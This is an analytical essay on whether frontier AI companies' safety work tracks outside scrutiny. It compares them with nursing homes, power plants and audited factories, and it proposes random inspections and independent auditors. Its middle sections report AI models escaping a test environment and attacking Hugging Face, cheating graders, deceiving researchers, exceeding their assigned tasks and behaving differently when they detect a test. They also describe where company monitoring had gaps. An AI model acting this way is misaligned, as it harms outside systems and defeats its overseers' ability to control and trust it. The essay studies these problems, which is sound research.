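Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They base this on how the checks work, not on a measurement such as the number of inspections. Financial auditors routinely see confidential records under established professional rules, and food producers test at several stages. Frontier AI companies mostly choose whether to allow outside evaluation, and an evaluator typically examines one version of a model once.

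The comparison predates almost all experience with SB 53, but the law probably does not change the conclusion much, because it added reports rather than inspections. European officials have more power to examine models directly, so the claim may become less true in Europe if they use that power. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more auditing. Still, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar gaps six months later.

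AI companies face less outside scrutiny than food producers or banks, but this does not prove that they are less careful. Audits like those in finance would not guarantee safety either. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI evaluators could easily end up in the same position because there are only a handful of frontier companies.

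## Does frontier AI safety work follow outside examination?

Nobody publishes daily staffing records for AI companies' safety teams, as the US government does for nursing homes. The claim that these companies' safety effort follows scrutiny therefore rests on inference from other industries and on a few episodes, mostly from 2026, that showed outsiders what a company had or hadn't done.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

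1. In other industries, organizations shift safety effort toward whatever outsiders examine.
2. Frontier AI companies face strong competition and would bear little of the harm from a serious accident.
3. Outsiders examine only part of the hazard.
4. So AI companies probably draw effort away from the part that nobody examines.

### How well the premises hold

Good evidence supports the first premise, but most of the measured shifts are small. American nursing homes raise staff hours by about 6% around an inspection, and air is 1.6% cleaner on days when pollution monitors run.

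Those organizations could also change their behavior within days. Some AI safety work can change as quickly, since a company can run tests in the weeks before a launch and stop the week after. Other work is slow to build and then stays in place. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI had to move its research jobs to more secure systems one by one, and many were still waiting a month later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company would find it hard to time such engineering to a launch, but it could still choose which systems to secure first based on who is likely to ask about them.

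On competition, some of the companies' own staff agree with the second premise. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

The claim about harm is true mainly of the worst accidents. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay in full for a billion-dollar accident if the victims could prove who caused it, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Fines add little to what a company would have to pay. Brittney Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that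 rate, the company would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in about half an hour.

Competition alone would make a company skimp on all its safety work. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a company suffers less for skimping where nobody is looking. That is plausible given the third premise, which few people dispute. Outside tests happen mostly around public releases, and California requires only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

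The conclusion that safety work follows outside examination could mean either that internal use loses safety staff or only that its share of them shrinks. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 60 working on public releases and 40 on internal use, and a new law creates release work for ten more. If the company hires ten people, the share working on internal use falls from 40% to 36%, but the number stays at 40. If it can't find ten qualified people and moves ten from internal use instead, only 30 are left there, and the law has made internal use more dangerous. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, so the second outcome is plausible for a year or two.

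However, the same work often improves safety both in releases and inside the company. A test that shows a model is good at hacking gives the company a reason to restrict what customers can do with it and to guard its own network. In that case, outside examination of releases would improve internal safety too.

### Differences between AI companies and other inspected firms

Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because the technology frightens them. In the earlier example of a firm with two sites, a manager who valued strangers' losses at only two and a half cents on the dollar would have protected the dangerous site. Safety researchers at AI companies presumably care much more than that. But the people who care most don't always control the budget, and Coxon's resignation suggests he had given up on changing the companies from inside.

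AI companies have also published bad news that outsiders probably couldn't have found. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw models getting unauthorized internet access in late May, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The company published a 37-page technical report the same day, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then found and disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). American nursing homes, by contrast, left out about 40% of the serious falls they were legally required to report.

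The disclosures were not entirely spontaneous. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and Anthropic's disclosure came after OpenAI's. Still, a company that cared only about scrutiny would have had little reason to mention the missed warning in May.

Another difference is that nobody can yet measure some of the hazards. People who can't tell how large a hazard is can't match their effort closely to it, so they need another guide. The obvious one is the list of dangers in their company's safety framework. Outsiders use the same list, so effort could end up focused on exactly what they examine, even if no one at the company were thinking about outside scrutiny.

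Companies' safety work may even have shaped the outside examination. Gallagher points out that California, New York and the European Union built their rules around frameworks that companies had already written. If lawmakers chose to examine what companies were already testing, a match between effort and examination proves little about which came first.

### Fuller frameworks as legal deadlines neared

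The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

One would expect this from companies that wanted to satisfy a requirement to have a document. But models became much more capable over the same period, so a company concerned only with hazard would also have had to revise its framework. Some of the weaknesses have an innocent explanation, since it is hard to set a numerical threshold for a danger that nobody can measure. This doesn't explain the missing audits or the unclear authority, which a company could fix without any new science.

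Two companies now have a framework for complying with the law that is separate from their own safety policy. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that had guided the company since 2023. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner because it defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. She doesn't quote any explanation from Anthropic for having two documents.

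OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 and gave its reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, including where OpenAI's practices go beyond the law. The older framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and, unlike the legal definitions, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model.

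A legal document that promises little is weak evidence that a company does little safety work. If the state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less, even if its engineers' work doesn't change. But the split means that California can enforce only the less demanding set of promises, at least on Gallagher's reading.

Companies may be even less likely to keep promises that outsiders can't check. In mid-2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team got only about 1–2%, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarizes. Outsiders couldn't see how the company used its chips. Chip scarcity is also a good explanation for the shortfall, because OpenAI needed the same chips to train and run its products. Sam Altman, the chief executive,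 told the New Yorker that his instincts don't match much of traditional AI safety thinking, and that OpenAI would still run safety projects "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### Disputes over promised tests and safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated its cybersecurity abilities "High". Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said at the start of the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

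OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and that these had confirmed the model's safety. Seven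 days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

If Gallagher is right about Deep Think, Google published its safety results when a model with a new name came out, although users had been using it for a week. A new model name attracts more reviewers than an updated mode does. But Google may have finished the tests before the update and published the results late, in which case its safety effort did not follow scrutiny.

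Gallagher also describes a clearer breach by xAI. In August 2025 the company set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. A single score could easily fall just below a threshold by chance, unlike the spike in ambulance arrivals at eight minutes.

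These disputes support the argument less than they first appear to. They all concern public releases, which outsiders examine most closely, so a company whose effort closely followed scrutiny should have been especially careful there. One answer is that the watchdogs could embarrass a company but not fine it, and embarrassment may not be enough to change what a company does. But in that case competition explains the episodes better than scrutiny does, because each company wanted to release a product and following a strict reading of its own rules would have delayed it.

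### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before suitable safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't keep making one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

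Karnofsky's argument is stronger than it may sound, because a company that must stop work if its own test gives a bad result has a reason to design a weak test, just as German banks had a reason to underestimate their borrowers' risk. Removing the requirement to stop might lead the company to test more honestly. But it also removes the main reason the test mattered, so it helps only if the company acts on bad results anyway.

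The change was probably not a response to scrutiny. According to Gallagher, the separate compliance framework already protected Anthropic from legal liability for breaking the pledge. Kaplan himself attributes the change to competition, an explanation that applies across the industry. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn promises of unilateral pauses, and that some of them refer to what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow down, but only if the other leading companies, including those in China, do so under the same verifiable terms.

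Scrutiny may still matter indirectly. No outsider could make Anthropic keep its promise or assure it that competitors would pause too. A rule that bound every company would affect Kaplan's calculation even if it didn't change Anthropic's own incentives.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 and argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture is broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces much of the essay. Robinson writes that OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He thinks this guarantees periodic failures, which will grow as models become more capable. He would prefer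 AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe.

Robinson describes a general shortage of time at OpenAI, with colleagues "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had the chance to consider larger changes. That sounds more like competition than like effort following scrutiny. His job gave him a close view of the work that outsiders see, so he would have been well placed to notice if OpenAI had been spending heavily on launch reports in staff time and neglecting everything else.

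The two could be connected, because launches have dates. When people are short of time, they finish work that has a deadline and put off improvements that don't. A launch report has a deadline and outside readers, while a better way to contain experimental models may have neither. Robinson concludes that much of the solution must come from stronger incentives outside the company.

He is one former employee, and he acknowledges hiring a public relations firm, though he says he alone decided to speak out. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also listed improvements to its security, training, monitoring and outside testing.

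### Safeguards inside and outside OpenAI

Robinson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, is also the best-documented case for comparing safeguards that customers see with those they don't. The safeguards were weaker where no outsider was looking. OpenAI's versions for customers came with standing instructions, automatic reviews of what the model was about to do, and classifiers (programs that detect unsafe behavior). The versions under test had none of these. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get.

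OpenAI was trying to measure the most its models could do in a cyberattack, which is an innocent reason for turning off safeguards that change what a model does. But during the tests OpenAI also didn't use its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to anything dangerous. Running them wouldn't have made the model less capable. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

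OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were its main training runs and employees' use of its best models. Before the attack, it was monitoring many of those training runs and a large majority of the work that its coding agents did for employees. On the simplest version of the argument, OpenAI wouldn't have done this monitoring, because hardly anyone outside could see it. Outside scrutiny also can't explain why OpenAI monitored the coding work but neglected the tests, since both were internal.

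Cost is a plausible reason that OpenAI left some activity unmonitored. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so monitoring $10 million of computing would cost about $2 million. A company that couldn't afford to monitor everything would leave out whatever it thought safest, and OpenAI may simply have misjudged which activity was safest.

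OpenAI's written policy is better evidence for the argument. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required a model with "High" abilities to have adequate safeguards before release. The policy also required safeguards during development only for models at the more extreme "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them. For models that reached "High" but not "Critical", the requirement therefore applied at the point when outsiders would first see the model.

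That rule makes sense if the main danger is misuse, because release gives the model to millions of people, some of them malicious. It makes much less sense if the danger is that a model will break into computers on its own, because a model in a company's research systems may have fewer safeguards and be closer to valuable targets than the version customers use. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before employees start using a model widely.

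### What OpenAI did before and after the attack became public

The timing of OpenAI's response might help show whether it acted out of fear of exposure or concern about the danger. In late May, a team noticed unauthorized internet access but did not set off a wider response. In early July, the models' activity overloaded a shared software service. OpenAI's security team removed the access it knew the models had gained, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders who handled this incident did not know how significant the earlier signs were. After the attack became public, the company paused a major part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

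OpenAI began responding before the public was watching. Its own security system raised the alarm on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests that day, before they had connected the activity to Hugging Face. The company's leaders learned how serious the danger was at almost the same time as the public did, so the later pause could have been a response to the danger or to public attention. OpenAI also told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. On August 7 it had determined that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which would have been a reason to tighten security even without the Hugging Face attack.

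A later incident offers a rough comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI had continued this work in May, when models also gained unauthorized internet access.

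Outside scrutiny was far more intense in September than in May, so this looks like effort following scrutiny. But OpenAI had also learned in July what a model might do with internet access, and its models had become more capable, so the company may have been responding to the risk itself.

### Models that OpenAI held back

The September pause also counts as evidence against the argument, because it was expensive and concerned a model that no customer could use. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October, is better known. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that in internal tests the model didn't always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

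OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and the company gave up sales because of them. This is evidence against the view that frontier companies care only about appearances.

Concern about hazard may not have been the only reason for the delay. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House. OpenAI had also released three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. Scrutiny is also strongest at release. Customers would soon have noticed a model that ignored instructions, so even a company that cared only about scrutiny might have held it back.

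The decision therefore shows that safety findings can stop a launch, at least when outsiders are paying close attention. It doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to an equally bad finding in a model meant only for its own researchers. The September pause comes closer to showing that, but by then outsiders were watching for this kind of incident.

By November 18 OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every internal use of its models that involves tools. It also now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment. OpenAI announced this the same week California sued it, but it had begun expanding its monitoring by August. The lawsuit may have influenced the announcement, but it can't have caused measures already in place.

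### The same problem inside the model

An AI model can also learn to satisfy whatever checks its work. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader overlooks something, the model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what people wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted.

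The models that attacked Hugging Face behaved similarly. Most had already got the answers to their test questions by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found the answers. In many cases they kept up the attack for days to pass this second check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores.

Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* that OpenAI reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results are a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise, much as a nursing home's staffing during an inspection is a poor guide to an ordinary week. A company could then sincerely work to reduce the risk it measures and still do too little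 about the actual risk.

### Observations that would settle the question

None of these cases isolates the effect of scrutiny, because danger, publicity and competition usually changed at the same time. Records that AI companies already hold could isolate it much better.

| Observation | If effort follows scrutiny | If effort follows hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on one model, used by employees and by customers, where the hazard is equal | Weaker for employees | About the same |
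| Staff hours and computing power spent on safety, week by week | Peak before a launch, then fall | Rise when a model gains new abilities or access |
| Response to equally serious incidents | Faster if outsiders know | Equally fast |
| Testing of updates just above and just below the point where a public report is due | Much less just below | About the same |

The first comparison is the most direct, but the hazards compared need to be similar. A company may reasonably do more to prevent misuse by customers than by employees, because customers are more likely to include criminals. It would be fairer to compare protection against a danger that exists in both settings, such as a model breaking into other computers on its own. If a company monitored 95% of customers' use for that danger and 40% of equally risky use by employees, hazard would not explain the gap. The company could still answer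 that monitoring research use costs more, so the comparison should include costs.

Weekly records of safety work would show whether it moves with the launch calendar, as payroll records did for nursing home staffing and inspections. A peak before launch would not be enough to show that the work follows scrutiny, since a launch also exposes the model to more people. It would be more revealing to look at weeks when employees first get a powerful new model and no launch is near, because the danger inside the company jumps then but outside interest does not.

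Incident records could show whether companies respond faster when outsiders know about an incident. According to The Decoder, METR found dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which models acted against their developers' intentions, and it wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious. Suppose a company's log contained 40 similar incidents, half of which outsiders knew about from the start. If the company stopped the activity within a day in 15 of the 20 known cases but in only five of the others, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Researchers would have to judge each incident's seriousness by what staff knew when they found it, because the incidents that turn out worst are also the most likely to become public.

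Model updates could provide a test like the one Naylor and colleagues used for banks close to a capital threshold. Two updates can improve a model by nearly the same amount yet fall on opposite sides of a company's line for a "substantial" change. A sharp drop in testing just below that line, or an unusual number of updates that stop just short of it, would be hard to explain by differences in hazard.

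OpenAI's new monitoring may also provide a test. It uses a great deal of computing power, and the company adopted it in a year of breaches, resignations and lawsuits. If OpenAI keeps running the monitoring after attention moves elsewhere, while the models remain at least as dangerous, that would be good evidence that its safety effort follows the actual risk.

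## Making examinations harder to anticipate or influence

Regulators can improve the scrutiny of AI companies without first knowing how closely those companies' safety effort follows it. If an examination comes without warning, runs all year or gives the company no say in the result, effort that follows scrutiny will match the actual risk more closely. Regulators in other industries have tried several such changes, and good evidence supports some of them.

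### Random inspections

A firm that can't tell when an inspector will come has to be ready all the time. California's workplace safety inspectors choose some of their targets at random within industries that have many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked this way with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The study found no effect on sales, jobs, credit ratings or firm survival. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated the savings to employers at billions of dollars a year.

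The US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the state selected workplaces to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

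The study shows that inspections prevent injuries, but not that they work because they are a surprise. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of surprise. In Los Angeles County, health inspectors often check all the food businesses in a hotel or food court on the same day, so once the first inspection starts, the other businesses can guess they are next. When inspectors visited only one business in the building, they found 7.75% more violations there and 16.3% more of the most serious ones. A little warning apparently let businesses hide or fix about one in seven of the most serious violations.

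When firms are chosen at random, inspectors spend some of their time at safe ones. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator's staff chose where to go, they visited half the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

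The Californian and Indian results are compatible if a regulator decides whom to inspect separately from when. California drew names at random only within dangerous industries. An inspector could likewise give a dangerous factory a 19% chance of a visit each week and a safe one a 2% chance. On average, the first would get about ten visits a year and the second about one, all at unpredictable times. There are so few frontier AI companies that a regulator could inspect all of them and choose the week and subject of each inspection at random. The simulation of American nursing homes suggested that unpredictable timing alone would increase the number of lives that inspections save by about a tenth.

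### Continuous measurement

Continuous measurement leaves no particular moment to prepare for. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) studied coal-fired power plants during the US government shutdown of winter 2018–19, which sent the Environmental Protection Agency's inspectors home. Sensors inside the smokestacks kept sending the agency readings of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, but checks on particles stopped because they depended on inspectors and on samples collected by hand.

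In the Resources interview *Pumping Up Pollution during Government Shutdowns, with Neha Khanna and Ruohao Zhang*, the researchers explain that satellite readings of particles near the plants rose 15–20% above normal and fell back quickly when the inspectors returned. The two gases did not increase. The plants had probably turned down the devices that remove particles from smoke, which cost money and energy to run.

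Continuous measurement may not be the only explanation, because plants need permits for the two gases and emitting more of them would have cost money. But a permit system works only if somebody measures the emissions. Plants in counties that already violated federal air standards hardly changed their behavior, probably because state and local inspectors were still active there.

Averaging measurements over time is a weaker version of continuous monitoring. For example, some proposals would score banks on the average of daily figures instead of one day's balance sheet. Both methods cover only what somebody chose to measure. An AI company could automatically log which models are running, what they can access and which safeguards are on. Running monitors is expensive, but recording whether they are switched on should cost very little.

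### Auditors whom the firm neither chooses nor pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who is supposed to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. Before researchers tried to reform the system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

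Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
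- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Rechecks at factories under the old system found 56% of readings within legal limits, but auditors had reported about 85%. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

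About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than in the comparison group, mainly because the dirtiest ones released cleaner water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, which makes sense because accurate audits gave a factory little reason to pollute less if the regulator was unlikely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

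Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though the second figure depends on strong assumptions. They introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly just for the visit.

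Frontier AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, though. Competent engineers measuring the same wastewater should get similar numbers, but competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, because the result depends on how skillfully they prompt it. A bonus for agreement could encourage both teams to use the same weak test. It would be better to reward an evaluator for finding a dangerous ability that the other team can reproduce.

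### Making missing data expensive

Even honest auditors cannot report what nobody recorded, and local air agencies face little penalty for monitoring gaps like those Mu and colleagues found in Jersey City. The US Acid Rain Program, which limits power plants' emissions through tradable permits, makes such gaps expensive. When a smokestack sensor stops working, the plant must fill the gap with an estimate of its emissions, which tends to be higher for longer gaps and for sensors with worse records.

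The official text, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, sets these estimates for sulfur dioxide:

| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | At least the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90–95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | At least the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
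| 80–90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | The same |

A plant that overestimates its emissions needs more permits, which gives it a reason to keep its sensors working (EPA, 2021). Plants had valid data for 99.4% of operating hours between 2015 and 2019. The rule probably helped, but plants may also have better equipment than local air agencies do, and there is no comparison with similar plants that were allowed to leave gaps in their data.

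A plant with a good record can still lose a few hours of data with little penalty, and a brief burst of pollution in those hours would go unrecorded. The percentiles also come from the plant's own past readings, so they would be too low if it had skipped its bad days before. In the earlier example of a county with 80 days at 8 micrograms of particles and ten at 26, a monitor that was off on every bad day never recorded more than 8, so filling the gaps with past highs still gives an average of 8. Filling them with a fixed value of 50 gives an average of 12.7, above the legal limit of 9. The worst-case value works best if it comes from something the organization can't influence.

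For AI, the equivalent would be to treat an untested model as dangerous. A company that hadn't tested whether a model could help make a biological weapon would have to protect the model as if it could. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

A harsh rule would punish companies for genuine equipment failures and could tempt them to invent data instead of admitting to a gap, so it also needs random rechecks.

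### Examiners inside the firm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants, and American bank supervisors keep teams dedicated to the largest banks. An examiner who comes in every day sees how the plant or bank runs in ordinary weeks and hears about problems before anyone writes a report. Unlike a surprise visitor with a fixed checklist, that examiner can also follow up on things the checklist doesn't cover.

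The benefit of resident inspectors is hard to measure because all similar American nuclear plants have them. The inspectors are also expensive, and one who works with the same engineers for years may start to see risks as they do, so the commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

A resident examiner at an AI company could see how staff use models the public has never heard of. An examiner at OpenAI might have heard about the unauthorized internet access in May 2026 and asked about it. She might also have underestimated the problem, as the company did.

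### How Chinese cities influenced their monitors

Even a well-designed examination can fail if the organization finds another way to reward the examiner. Until 2016, Chinese cities ran their own air monitors, and the central government judged city leaders partly on the readings. Officials sometimes sprayed water near the monitors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The central government then hired six private firms to run nearly 1,500 monitoring stations. It paid the operating costs itself and gave each firm cities in several distant provinces, to make close ties with local officials less likely.

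Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began to buy more from the firm that was monitoring them. The probability that a city had given its monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. After such a contract, the pollution that the stations reported fell, but satellite readings didn't change. Local authorities also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometers of a station. By a rough calculation, in cities that gave their monitoring firm a contract, these contracts undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform.

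The contracts increased only where city leaders were young enough to be promoted, which is hard to explain if firms won them just because they already had staff and equipment in the city. The size of the effect is less certain because the contracts weren't assigned at random. Fisman and colleagues argue that this probably makes their estimate too low, because a firm might report cleaner air before it gets a contract, in the hope of winning one.

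A central fund for AI audits would not be enough to make evaluators independent if they could also sell consulting to the company they audit, depend on it for free computing power or hope for jobs there. Brundage and colleagues want strict limits on such ties, but these may be hard to meet because there are few frontier companies to work for. In other industries, an audit firm that gets 10–15% of its fees from one client may lose its claim to independence. An evaluator that worked only for six frontier companies would get an average of about 17% of its fees from each.

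### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, each giving outsiders more confidence than the one before. The last column shows which of the remedies each level includes.

| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | None |
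| 2 | Safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Some continuous monitoring |
| 3 | All models and their internal workings, any decision or process | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring, lasting access like a resident examiner's, payment from outside the company |
| 4 | All of this, plus hardware checks and logs that reveal tampering | Permanent | Several million dollars a year | Those at level 3, plus unannounced inspections and several independently selected teams |

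A level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for what she can't see. A level 2 auditor can catch sloppy work or selectively chosen results, but probably not deliberate fraud. A level 3 auditor should uncover most concealment. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is trying hard to deceive her, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it suggested that levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

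Surprise examinations are unusually easy at AI companies because so much of their work leaves digital records. An examiner can choose a past week at random and review its records. The company can't prepare, because the examiner chooses the week only after it ends. Unannounced inspections appear only at level 4, alongside technology that doesn't yet exist, but a level 2 auditor could use this method now if the company couldn't edit the records.

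### Proposals in Washington

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None has become law.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the nuclear model because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

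Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under an approval requirement, a bad examination result can stop a release. But the examination is tied to a date the company chooses, so it lacks the benefits of random timing.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. A July bill of the same name, which Trahan cosponsored, would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These audits would resemble those in the Gujarat experiment only if someone other than the company chose and paid the auditor.

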